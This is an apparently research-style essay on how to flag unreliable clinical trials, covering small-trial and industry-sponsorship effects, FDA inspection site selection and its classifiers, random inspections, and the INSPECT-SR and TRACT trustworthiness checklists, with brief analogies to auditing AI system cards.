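The evidence that small trials report larger effects is stronger. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 large trials of COVID-19 treatments (median 1,374 participants) with 175 small ones (median 126). The ratio of odds ratios was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.95), where a value below 1 means that small trials reported larger effects. The ratio was 0.81 when the comparison limited the small trials to those published in or before the year of the first large one, when doctors had little else to rely on.

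For example, sixteen small trials of colchicine, a gout drug, gave a combined odds ratio for death of 0.78, which suggested a worthwhile benefit. Four large trials with more than 22,000 patients gave 1.01, which suggested no benefit. For corticosteroids, however, the small trials gave 0.91 and the one large trial gave 0.89, so dismissing the small trials would have meant rejecting a correct result.

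Larger effects in small trials don't have to come from bias. According to *Cochrane: the unfinished symphony of research synthesis*, patients in small trials may be selected more strictly and follow the treatment more closely, although the larger effects are often due to poor methods. Kim and colleagues also discuss publication bias. Journals may reject a small trial with no clear result as too small to show anything, but accept an equally small trial that happened to find a big effect. Checking the published trial more closely would not reveal this, because the evidence is in the unpublished trials.

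Single-center trials also report larger effects than multicenter trials. *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* combined two earlier studies and found a ratio of 0.78 between the two kinds of trial (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.91). But single-center trials tend to be small, and in one of the two studies, adjusting for size made the difference statistically insignificant. *The evolution of assessing bias in Cochrane systematic reviews of interventions*, which seems to describe the same two studies, says that the difference persisted after that adjustment. It is therefore unclear how much the number of centers helps to identify biased trials once their size is known.

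The most useful counts of bias ratings come from research on hormones and metabolism. González-González, Dorsey-Treviño and colleagues (2019), in *Trustworthiness of randomized trials in endocrinology*, rated 292 trials from leading journals and found 50 (17%) at high risk of bias. The table shows the result of flagging each kind of trial, excluding a few trials that did not report their funding or number of centers.

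| Trials flagged | Number | At high risk | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single center | 129 | 36 (28%) | 1.63 |
| Few centers | 56 | 7 (13%) | 0.73 |
| Many centers | 101 | 7 (7%) | 0.40 |
| For-profit funding | 148 | 17 (11%) | 0.67 |
| Non-profit funding | 109 | 22 (20%) | 1.18 |
| Mixed funding | 31 | 9 (29%) | 1.70 |

Flagging single-center trials catches 72% of the high-risk trials with a lift of 1.63, much better than registration did in Lindsley's data. Part of this advantage comes from counting only high-risk trials as flawed. If moderate-risk trials count too, the base rate rises to 60% and the lift drops to 1.14.

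The number of centers had almost no relationship with a low-risk rating after González-González and colleagues adjusted for funding, design and other characteristics, which lowered the odds ratio from 1.85 to 1.05. Running a trial at one hospital may therefore do little harm in itself, and single-center trials may simply be more likely to have other weaknesses. That matters to someone designing a trial, but someone choosing which trials to scrutinize can still use the signal if single-center trials in the new set also tend to have those weaknesses. Combining several signals didn't help much, since the model of which trials were at low risk had an AUC of only 0.6.

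### Industry trials get good ratings and favorable results

As the funding rows in the table show, flagging every trial with for-profit funding would find high-risk trials less often than choosing at random. After adjustment, the odds of a low-risk rating were about twice as high for these trials as for those with non-profit funding. In the heart trials, too, industry-funded trials got better ratings for allocation concealment and for keeping patients and staff unaware of the treatment.

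Industry-funded trials more often produce results that favor the sponsor. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-funded studies of drugs and devices with studies funded in other ways. Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable efficacy results (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). On standard bias ratings, the review found no difference between the two groups in sequence generation, allocation concealment, follow-up or selective reporting. Industry studies were 1.25 times as likely to have a low risk of bias from blinding.

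A ratio of 1.27 is a modest signal. If half of all studies have industry funding, those studies are about 1.12 times as likely as the average study to report favorable results, and a favorable result may be correct.

The flag is even weaker among prominent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials, of which 409 had at least some industry funding. The conclusions favored the sponsor's treatment in 279 of the 303 trials that only industry funded (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). The odds ratio between the two groups is 2.9, but 89% of all 409 trials favored the sponsor, so the lift for industry-only funding is just 1.03. The problem is more extreme for system cards. The developer publishes every card, so a flag for developer involvement cannot rank one above another,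 though it could separate the first-party tests within a card from the third-party ones.

Siena and colleagues also found no simple link between openness about methods and independence. Full protocols were available for 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 72% of the others. Raw data were already available for one of the 303 industry-only trials and 15 of the others. Ranking trials by missing documents could therefore favor either group, depending on which document was counted.

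### The fairness of the question

A risk-of-bias rating mostly measures whether a trial answered its own question fairly. A sponsor can get a low-risk rating on every point and still choose a question with an answer that favors its product. For example, a company might compare a high dose of its cholesterol drug with a low dose of a rival's. The trial could be properly randomized and blinded, and correctly find that the company's drug lowered cholesterol more, but a doctor would learn very little from it about which drug is better at comparable doses.

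Something similar seems to have happened with statins, the main class of cholesterol drugs. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, studied 192 trials that compared a statin with another statin or a different kind of drug. They cite a review of 42 trials in which almost all the comparisons between statins used nonequivalent doses. Of the 192 trials they studied, 189 measured only indirect indicators of health, such as cholesterol levels, rather than heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

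The test drug in each comparison was the newer statin, or the only statin if the other drug was not one. Among the 95 trials with disclosed industry funding, the odds of a result favoring the test drug were 20 times as high when its own manufacturer paid for the trial, and the odds of a favorable conclusion were 35 times as high. The confidence intervals are very wide (4 to 93 for results and 7 to 168 for conclusions). Odds ratios this large are also easy to misread, because an odds ratio of 20 would raise a 10% chance of a favorable result to 69%, which is only about seven times as high. The link between sponsorship and favorable findings is still by far the strongest relationship in this literature.

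In the same data, Bero and colleagues found no clear difference in results or conclusions between industry-funded trials and all the others. Companies on both sides of a comparison count as "industry", and they want opposite results. To use sponsorship well, a reader has to record which product the sponsor sells, which the usual category leaves out. This is easy to record when the funder is disclosed, but 37% of the trials disclosed no funding source.

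A simpler way to favor a drug than mismatching doses is to test it against a placebo, which is easier to beat than a good existing treatment. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reviewed 157 trials in leading journals and found that those with industry funding were more likely to use a placebo or no comparator, and more likely to report positive results. *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations* found that companies testing psychiatric and neurological drugs in children were less likely than other sponsors to compare them with another active drug. A placebo can be a legitimate choice, however, because the US Food and Drug Administration recommends testing new antidepressants against both a placebo and the current standard treatment.

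Sponsors can also bias how a trial's results are interpreted. The Cochrane review found that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83). A reader can quickly check whether they agree by comparing the abstract's last sentence with the main result.

### Do sponsors just back better drugs?

Companies have a reason to spend money on drugs they expect to work, and if they choose well, their trials should succeed more often even without bias. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) rejects this explanation. He argues that non-industry funding has no consistent tendency to skew results, so the gap in the Cochrane review must come from bias, and reviewers should treat industry funding as a standard risk-of-bias item. His premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because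 two groups of unbiased trials would still differ in their results if one group tested more promising drugs.

A fairer comparison holds the drugs constant. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, collected double-blind randomized trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors had tested the same drugs against each other. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35.

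Oostrom also found that companies do test more effective drugs, as the benign explanation holds, and that they choose weaker comparison drugs. Both tendencies exaggerate the sponsor's influence in a simple comparison like Cochrane's. Neither can explain the 49%, because that figure comes from comparing trials of the same drugs. She also could not explain it by differences in dose, trial length, trial size, or the patients' age, sex and initial severity.

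Most of the difference came from publication bias. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. So each published trial could be sound while the published trials together were misleading. This is probably the main reason standard ratings miss the problem, since reviewers rate one trial at a time. Sponsorship is therefore a poor reason to recheck a trial's randomization, but a better reason to look for unpublished trials of the same drug and to ask whether the comparison was sensible.

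The pattern is not universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a relationship between industry funding and positive results and six did not. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the reverse pattern in the results of animal experiments. Even there, conclusions favored the drug in 18 of 19 studies with some industry sponsorship, compared with 21 of 28 without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

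Registration seems to weaken the influence of sponsors. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and smaller in trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov than in unregistered ones. Other rules and habits changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Still, an unregistered trial that favors its sponsor's drug is probably more suspect than its registration status or funding alone would suggest.

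## How the US drug regulator chose trial sites to inspect

Reviewers who rate risk of bias mostly work from published reports, but inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can visit the hospital or clinic and compare the submitted data with the patients' records. These visits take a lot of staff time, and a company's application to market one drug can include data from hundreds of sites. In *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FDA generally inspects three to five clinical investigators (the people, usually doctors, who run a trial at a particular site) per application. The trade magazine *Applied Clinical Trials* put the figure at 1% of the investigators listed in new drug applications.

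FDA has also been doing fewer inspections. GAO found that inspections of clinical research peaked in fiscal year 2017 and later fell by nearly half, which FDA officials attributed to the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. According to Cochran's *Thousands of Sites, Less Than 100 Investigators*, the agency has fewer than 100 inspectors. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* shows that the agency's drug center finalized the results of 395 inspections of clinical investigators that year, down from 468 the year before.

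### The site selection tool

*Clinical Trials Face New Enforcement Models* (Wechsler, 2010) reports that FDA traditionally visited four or five sites per application, usually in major trials with high enrollment. In 2010, FDA's drug center began piloting the Clinical Investigator Site Selection Tool, which gives every site in an application a risk score. Wechsler's indicators include the number of patients enrolled, how well the drug worked at the site, past violations of the trial's written plan (its protocol), serious adverse events, dropouts and the investigator's financial conflicts of interest. Later versions also used complaints and the time since FDA last inspected the site.

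The weights in FDA's site-selection tool came from expert opinion. *Comparing methods for clinical investigator site inspection selection* (Hein, Rantou and Schuette, 2019) reports that experts from several FDA offices were interviewed and identified 21 attributes that might be related to the result of an inspection, then ranked them by importance in a second round. The tool converts each indicator into a measure of risk, applies a weight and combines the results into a total. A site's total is meaningful only relative to other sites in the same data, so there is no fixed score above which FDA must inspect. By 2024, the tool had 23 attributes, according to GAO.

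Some of these indicators probably measure how much a problem would matter rather than how likely it is. Bad data from a site with 200 patients can distort a trial's result more than bad data from a site with five, even if the larger site is no more likely to have a problem. A high score may therefore be a good reason to visit a site even if it doesn't reliably predict what inspectors will find.

FDA staff make the final choice of sites, partly because the tool leaves out relevant information. Alfaro (2024), in *FDA’s Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs*, explains that the tool counts protocol violations but doesn't capture how significant they were, how much one site influenced the trial's result, or what problems the sponsor has raised. FDA was still using the tool in late 2024, and HHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2024) says it uses artificial intelligence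 but doesn't explain how.

### Three methods that rarely agreed

Hein and colleagues compared the tool with two other ways of choosing sites, using five applications that companies submitted between 2013 and 2018. The smallest covered 29 sites and about 135 patients, and the largest nearly 700 sites and about 15,000 patients. The applications averaged 304 sites. The researchers didn't know which sites the FDA had inspected or what the inspectors had found.

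The FDA sorts inspection results into three classes. "No action indicated" means inspectors found nothing objectionable. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found problems too minor for regulatory action, and "official action indicated" means they found problems serious enough to require it.

The second method used classifiers, models that learn from past inspections to predict the results of new ones. Two classifiers from 2016 predicted all three classes from 13 indicators, and three from 2017 predicted only whether inspectors would find a problem of either kind. The third method was commercial software that looks for outliers. It compares each site's data with data from all the others and calculates how likely such differences would be by chance. This method needs no past inspections, but it assumes that sites in the same trial should differ only through chance and known factors, such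 as the ethnic mix of their patients.

The expert score and the outlier software ranked sites very differently. Their rank correlation averaged 0.21 across the five applications and ranged from −0.41 to 0.50, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The paper's results section gives the average as −0.21 because a low p-value from the software means a suspicious site. With either sign convention, the two methods tended to rank sites in opposite orders in at least one application.

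Hein and colleagues also ran the outlier software on individual patients' data and again on summary figures for each site. The average correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.29. The summary figures are closer to metadata, so this is a discouraging result for anyone hoping to use easily collected facts instead of examining the full data.

The classifiers agreed more often, but they had only two possible answers because Hein and colleagues had merged the two kinds of problem. The pair that agreed most, a 2016 and a 2017 random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), gave the same answer for about 65% of sites. They would have agreed on 54% of sites if each had flagged 36% at random, roughly the share of sites with problems in the 2017 training data.

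The disagreement between the two models shows, even without any inspections, that at least one of them did worse on the new applications than in its original test. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. These two disagreed on about 35% of sites, so their error rates must add up to at least that much. When their developers tested them on past inspections, the error rates were 11% and 14%, which add up to only 25%.

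The low correlation between the two rankings is weaker evidence. Serious problems are rare, so two scores could order hundreds of ordinary sites differently and still both put the worst site near the top. The methods may also detect different problems, and Hein and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need to combine them. A high correlation wouldn't have proved that the methods worked, since both scores could rely on the same misleading indicator.

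Hein and colleagues compared the predictions with the inspection results using color-coded charts, because they had too few inspections for statistical tests. No method was clearly the most accurate. The 2017 classifiers seemed best at finding sites with problems, but they also flagged many sites without problems. The outlier software raised the fewest false alarms but missed more problems, and the expert score and the 2016 classifiers fell in between.

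### What 89% accuracy can hide

The 2016 classifiers had seemed to work very well in their original test, which used 3,561 sites that FDA inspected between 2013 and 2015. The two best versions had an overall accuracy of 89% and a sensitivity of 95% for official action, the most serious class.

About 43 of the sites (1.2%) were in that class, and the random forest's sensitivity of 95% means that it found 41 of them. As with the models of trial termination, overall accuracy barely reflects this result, because missing all 43 would have lowered it by only 1.2 percentage points.

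Accuracy does put a limit on the number of false alarms. The random forest was wrong about 386 sites. Two of these errors were serious sites that it missed. Each of the other 384 was either a false alarm for official action or a confusion between the two milder classes, and the published figures don't separate them. If all 384 were false alarms, then:

Precision = 41 ÷ (41 + 384) = 9.6%

Lift = 9.6% ÷ 1.2% = 8

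The true precision could be anywhere from 9.6% to 100%. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because the developers deliberately set a low threshold for predicting official action. The model predicted official action whenever its estimated chance was more than 9.3% of the chance of the more likely of the two milder classes.

Even in the worst case, the model's lift of 8 would be far above what sponsor type or registration achieved in the earlier studies. But the developers tried many versions and picked the best using the same 43 serious sites, which tends to exaggerate performance. The model would also flag more sites than FDA can inspect. In the worst case, it would flag 12% of sites, or about 36 in an average application, when FDA can visit three to five.

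Serious findings seem to have become rarer, which would lower precision further. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) counted 2,435 routine inspections of clinical investigators for drug applications between 2017 and 2023. Eight of them (0.3%) ended in official action. At that base rate, the worst-case precision would fall to about 3%.

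### Blank fields

The classifiers could not score a site with missing data, and some indicators were often missing. In some of the studies that Hein and colleagues used, the financial disclosure field was blank for up to 100% of sites. They could not drop the field, because their models were already trained to use it, so they estimated the missing values from the rest of the data. When the field is blank for a whole study, these estimates add no new information about any site's finances.

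The estimates also rest on the untestable assumption that whether a value is missing depends only on the data that are present. If investigators with conflicts of interest were more likely to leave the field blank, filling it in would remove a warning sign. The 2017 classifiers did include one indicator for missing data, which recorded whether a site's results on the drug's effectiveness were absent. Recording gaps separately and testing whether they predict anything is also the better approach for people who want to use gaps in AI system cards as a signal.

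### What the inspections could not show

The comparison also had a selective labels problem, because the FDA had used the site selection tool to help choose which sites to inspect in three of the five applications. Inspectors would seldom have visited a bad site with a low score, so nobody can calculate the tool's sensitivity.

The classifiers had a similar problem because they learned only from sites that FDA had decided to inspect, but then had to classify hundreds of sites that it probably never would have inspected. This may help explain why they disagreed so much on the new applications. Hein and colleagues add that some sites in the five applications may also have been in the training data, which would make the classifiers look better than they were. The drug company Roche built a similar model from its own audits and inspections, and *Harnessing the Power of Quality Assurance Data*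 warns that the model's estimates leave out any risk that past audits did not regularly detect.

The inspection result is also an imperfect reference standard. Inspectors recommend a class, but reviewers at FDA's drug center make the final decision. GAO found that between fiscal years 2012 and 2020, reviewers chose a milder class in nearly 60% of the cases where inspectors had recommended official action. In the later data from McGuire and colleagues, they did so in 18 of 26 cases. Reviewers can have good reasons for this, such as documents that the site finds after the visit. Still, a model trained on the final classes partly learns how reviewers decide.

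The classes also measure rule violations, which are not quite the same as bad data. Alfaro describes a trial in which a doctor had to rate patients before a three-hour infusion. At one site, the doctor entered the ratings after the infusion, apparently from memory, and sometimes used a colleague's login. The FDA classified the inspection as voluntary action, the middle class, but its staff doubted the data enough to recommend a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether questionable data change a trial's result. If the tool flagged this site, an evaluation that counted only official action would treat the flag as a false alarm.

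A better standard might be whether an inspection changed how FDA handled the data. GAO cites a preliminary FDA analysis of brand-name drug applications with inspections between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. For 21% of them, reviewers recommended steps such as excluding data or asking for more information.

### Inspecting some sites at random

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to choose some sites at random. If every site has a known chance of selection, the sites inspectors visit can represent those they don't, including those with low scores. Random visits may also deter misconduct.

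Judging whether FDA targets its inspections well requires knowing how often inspectors would find problems at randomly chosen sites. In the data from McGuire and colleagues, which cover seven years of inspections, 19% of inspected clinical investigators had at least one problem. If inspectors would also find problems at 19% of randomly chosen sites, FDA's selection process has a lift of 1, meaning it does no better than chance. If they would find problems at only 6%, the lift is about 3. McGuire and colleagues had no unselected sites to compare, so their analysis cannot show which is true.

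Random inspections take many years to measure a rare outcome. Suppose the drug center chose 40 of its roughly 400 yearly inspections at random, and that random sites had problems as often as the inspected ones did. Inspectors would find about seven sites a year in the voluntary-action class, enough for a usable estimate after a few years. They would find a site that needed official action only about once every eight years. FDA could use random inspections to test how well the tool predicts ordinary problems, but not how well it predicts the worst ones. People who check AI evaluations could also reserve a few checks for randomly chosen unflagged evaluations, and they would learn more from each check if serious flaws are more common in those evaluations than at trial sites.

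FDA has inspected randomly selected investigators on a large scale once, though for medical devices. Applied Clinical Trials' *Medical Device Compliance* (2009) reports that the agency's device center inspected 200 of them between 2003 and 2007. Eight (4%) received a warning letter, which FDA sends for significant violations. Of the center's other inspections in the same period, 14% led to a warning letter.

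That ratio of 3.5 suggests the usual selection process was much better than chance at finding serious violations. But some of the non-random inspections followed complaints, which are much more specific than a risk score, and the random ones covered only studies still in progress. The ratio therefore doesn't show how well routine facts about a site would identify serious violations on their own. Milder results were about equally common in both groups.

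The random sample also allows a fair test of individual signals, since nobody had picked the sites for looking suspicious.

| Signal | Investigators flagged | Warning letters | Lift | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor monitored the site itself | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 | 100% |
| No reported training in good clinical practice | 52 | 7 (13%) | 3.4 | 88% |
| First FDA inspection | 152 | 8 (5%) | 1.3 | 100% |

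Sponsors had hired an outside company to monitor the other 180 investigators, none of whom received a warning letter. A lift of 10 with no misses is remarkable for such a simple signal, but it is based on eight letters, and FDA noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. Confirming the pattern would require a second random sample.

In 2002, the FDA's device center planned to repeat the sampling to measure whether compliance improved. Mulero (2018) reported in *FDA Pilots New Site Selection Process for Inspections of Device Facilities* that one of the center's statisticians called its methods for selecting sites "ad-hoc". The center was then piloting software to rank sites statistically.

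The drug center does not appear to inspect a random share of sites. FDA lists the factors it considers for research inspections, including compliance history, complaints, enrollment and data anomalies, but does not mention random selection. Neither does GAO in its account of how the center chooses sites. Cochran writes that FDA inspects "a representative sample" of sites and also that it uses data analytics to assess the most critical ones. Sites chosen because they are critical are not representative, so their inspection results can't be generalized to other sites.

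The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has gone further, at least on paper, by choosing some inspections at random. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Managing MHRA inspection* (2026) tells hospital staff that the regulator gives priority to the highest-risk organizations but also randomly picks a few medium- and low-risk ones. Inspecting these can reveal problems that a risk score missed. The MHRA's own guidance included random selection in 2025, but the version updated in April 2026, *Clinical trials for medicines*, no longer mentions it, so it is unclear whether the practice continues.

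## Screening trials for unreliable or invented data

Unlike FDA inspectors, most people who rely on a trial see only the published report, which can look sound even if the investigators invented the patients. They can write that a computer generated the random sequence, that staff hid it in sealed envelopes and that nobody knew who got the drug. A reviewer assessing risk of bias would rate that trial well, because reviewers rate the methods the report describes and assume that someone carried them out.

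Cochrane calls a study "problematic" if there are serious questions about its data or findings, whether or not a journal has retracted it. The cause may be fraud or an honest mistake, such as a coding error that swaps the drug and placebo groups. Nobody knows how common such trials are. Mol, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*, cite John Carlisle's review of patient-level data from trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He judged that 44% of these trials contained false data and that 26% were entirely fabricated. One journal's submissions may not be typical, but suspect trials have affected research on important questions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, reviews that included such trials suggested that the drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths, but later high-quality trials found little or no benefit.

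### Trying out 72 checks

INSPECT-SR is an international project, led by researchers at the University of Manchester and Cochrane, to give reviewers a standard way of finding problematic trials. The team began with 102 checks from earlier research and its own experience, and asked 71 people who had assessed suspicious studies to comment on them. Their suggestions brought the list to 116. The team then removed 40 checks that require each patient's data, which reviewers rarely have, and four that were impractical, leaving 72.

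Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, applied these 72 checks to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. An assessor recorded each check as a pass, a possible fail, a fail or "not feasible", then judged whether there were concerns about the trial's authenticity. A second person reviewed the work. Assessors had some concerns about 24 trials (25%) and serious concerns about six (6%). Only two of these 30 trials had been retracted or had a published expression of concern, a journal's notice that a paper may have a problem.

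Removing the 30 trials left 11 of the 50 meta-analyses with no trials. This overstates the problem, because the researchers chose small meta-analyses to limit the work, and 27 of the 50 contained only one trial. None of the meta-analyses that kept at least one trial gained or lost statistical significance. That probably understates the effect of removing suspect trials, since a single-trial meta-analysis was excluded from this comparison if its trial was removed.

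Many checks were hard to apply. For 98% of trials, assessors could not check whether the patients' case records contained more data than the paper reported. They also struggled with checks that compared many papers by the same authors. For 84% of trials, for example, they could not check whether the numbers of dropouts across an author's trials varied as much as chance would produce. Applying the full list took more than three hours for 40 of the trials.

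Other checks were feasible but easy to misread. When assessors checked whether the statistical tests of outcomes were correct, they recorded a fail or possible fail for about a fifth of trials. Some of these trials were probably fine, because papers print rounded averages, and recalculating a p-value from rounded figures often gives a slightly different answer. Assessors also questioned 28% of trials because the spread of patients' characteristics differed too much between groups, but the standard test for this gives too many false alarms when the data are skewed. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that such mistakes may have made assessors unduly suspicious. The assessors also had little or no familiarity with the medical topic in 23 of the 50 reviews, which must have made it harder to judge what was plausible. The 32% figure is therefore the share of trials that worried an assessor, and the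 share with false data could be much lower.

### The final tool

The project then asked experts to rate a revised list of 69 checks. A check went forward if at least 80% of the experts scored its usefulness at 7 or more out of 9, and 29 checks met that threshold. After meetings and votes, 21 remained. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) arranges them in four domains.

| Domain | Checks | What the reviewer looks for |
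|---|---|---|
| Post-publication notices | 3 | A retraction or expression of concern for this trial, or for others by the same team |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Doubtful ethics approval, late or absent registration, conflicts between the paper and the registry entry, implausible recruitment, and methods beyond the team's reported resources |
| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text or tables, text that doesn't fit the study, and duplicated or altered images |
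| Results | 11 | Implausible or impossible numbers, contradictions, and errors in the statistics |

Some checks on results need only arithmetic. For example, if 20 patients each give a whole-number score, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.27 is impossible. Other checks, such as judging whether a treatment effect is too large to believe, need medical knowledge. The first two domains are closer to metadata, though deciding what is "implausible" still requires judgment.

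The reviewer rates each domain as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, then rates the whole trial at least as severely as its worst domain, without adding up points. A single failed check doesn't always mean serious concerns, although a retraction usually does. The quick and decisive checks come first, and a reviewer who finds a serious problem can stop there. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people assess each trial independently, exclude those with serious concerns, and test whether the review's conclusions change when they also exclude those with some concerns. In user testing, the median time per trial was 45 minutes, which is much less than three hours but still too long for someone with hundreds of trials to sort.

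### No relationship with risk of bias

In the study of 95 trials, Wilkinson and colleagues compared the assessors' concerns with the risk-of-bias ratings in the original Cochrane reviews. They found a relationship only for allocation concealment, where assessors unexpectedly had concerns more often about trials rated as low or unclear risk than about those rated as high risk (p = 0.01). This could be due to chance, since the researchers tested several types of bias. Fabrication could also explain it, because an honest investigator may admit that staff could predict the next patient's treatment, while someone inventing a trial has no reason to include such a flaw.

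With only 30 trials under suspicion, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also left out ten reviews that used a newer version of the risk-of-bias tool. Still, a good bias rating didn't rule out concerns about authenticity, and there is good reason to expect the two to differ.

A score that detects one kind of flaw may not help find another. Suppose that 20 of 100 trials are biased and ten contain invented data, and that the two problems are unrelated. A perfect test for bias would flag 20 trials, of which two would contain invented data on average. A random draw of 20 would also contain two on average, so the test's lift for invented data is 1. Combining signs of both problems into a single total may not help much, because a fabricated trial can score well enough on its clearly described methods to offset its implausible numbers. Keeping the ratings separate avoids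 this. The INSPECT-SR team advises assessing trustworthiness first, since there is little point in rating the randomization of a trial that may never have happened.

### Recruitment that is too fast

A trial can enroll only as many patients as its clinics see. If one clinic sees 20 new patients with the disease each month, and half of them are eligible and agree to join, it can enroll 60 in six months. A report of 200 would need an explanation, such as a second clinic or a list of existing patients. Mol and colleagues suggest estimating these limits from the prevalence of the disease and the capacity of the centers. They also check whether the time between the end of recruitment and the submission of the paper is long enough for follow-up. For instance, a fertility trial that counts live births cannot be finished four months after the last embryo transfer.

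In the 95 trials, assessors were more likely to have overall concerns when recruitment seemed implausible for the time available (p = 0.0005) or for the local frequency of the disease (p = 0.0004). These were two of 11 checks where failure was associated with overall concern. But the same assessors did the checks and gave the overall verdict, so the result may show only what made them suspicious, not whether fast recruitment identifies false data.

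Slow enrollment, by contrast, is a warning that a trial will stop early. The INSPECT-SR guidance advises against penalizing a trial for recruiting too few patients. A model that treats faster enrollment as always better could therefore rank an invented trial among the safest. Recording both the actual pace and the fastest pace the sites could plausibly manage would be better. Similarly, a reader of an AI evaluation could compare the hours of expert testing reported in a system card with the number of testers and the days available before release.

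### Registration, ethics approval and authorship

Mol and colleagues expect investigators to register a trial before it starts, or at most two weeks after recruitment begins. Late registration allows someone to write the plan after seeing, or inventing, the results. Screeners should take the registration date from the registry, because authors' statements are unreliable. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* examined trials registered late. Authors answered an optional question about registration for 72 of these trials, and for 60 (83%) they wrongly claimed to have registered in advance.

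Late or missing registration was another of the 11 checks associated with concern about authenticity. But 56% of the trials failed or possibly failed it, so its lift could not exceed 1.8 even if it had caught every suspicious trial. Data on retractions suggest that the actual lift is lower. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found that 18.7% of 1,330 retracted trials were registered, compared with 31% of the trials in Lindsley's Cochrane sample. If Lindsley's sample is typical of all trials, lack of registration has a lift of 0.813 ÷ 0.687, or about 1.2, for retraction. The estimate is rough because the two sets of trials may differ in age and subject. Flagging industry-funded trials would be even less useful here, because only 2.6% of the retracted trials had industry funding.

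Mol and colleagues check for ethics approval by looking for the committee's name and a reference number. These are easy to record, but a missing statement may only mean that the authors left it out. In the 95 trials, evidence of approval by a specific committee was not among the 11 checks associated with overall concern, although a broader question about unethical practice was. The sample could have been too small to show a real relationship, and the final tool kept a check on ethics approval.

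Improbable authorship mostly means too few authors for the work. Mol and colleagues are wary of trials with three or fewer authors, especially if several hospitals took part, because a large trial normally needs statisticians and other specialists. They also question anyone who publishes more than about three trials a year as first author, particularly if all the patients come from one institution. The 11 checks also left out whether the author list made sense, and the final INSPECT-SR tool has no separate check for it. Reviewers instead look at the team's other retractions and at whether its resources match its methods.

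The longer list also included the trial's country, which is probably the easiest signal to collect, but the final tool leaves it out. There is little good evidence on how misconduct varies between countries, and using location as a warning sign would penalize honest researchers for where they work.

### How far anyone has tested these tools

Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* (2025) says that reviewers previously lacked an approach built on "consensus and validated methods" and that INSPECT-SR fills the gap. The tool is based on consensus, but calling it validated is premature because nobody has published its sensitivity or specificity. In user testing, 37 of 40 people thought their own judgments were reasonable, which is a good sign for the instructions but doesn't show that the judgments were right.

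Researchers have proposed at least seven tools for spotting trials with unreliable or invented data, and none has been formally validated. *Investigating the trustworthiness of randomized controlled trials in osteopathic research* (Sénéquier, 2025) lists the lack of validated tools as a limitation. Mol and colleagues say that TRACT, their 19-item triage checklist, is not yet validated. When they piloted it, users gave the same yes-or-no answer 65% of the time, but two people answering at random with the same probability of saying yes would agree at least 50% of the time.

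Users of TRACT also disagree about what counts as failing. Its developers suggest investigating a trial more closely when most items raise major concerns. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* used a cut-off score of 8, which it described as arbitrary. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a review of a fertility treatment, failed trials that had major concerns in even one domain. All 14 of its full-text trials that had not provided raw data failed, often because of late or missing registration. Seven of the eight trials with raw data had no major concerns, but the reviewers assessed those with a different tool. The 14 failures may all have been deserved, but failing every trial does not help reviewers decide which to investigate first.

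Wilkinson and colleagues advise against using retraction as the reference standard for testing these tools. Journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary, so a tool may be right to raise concerns about a trial that has not been retracted. Retraction is also slow. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the median delay was 21 months, and a quarter of the trials took more than seven years to be retracted.

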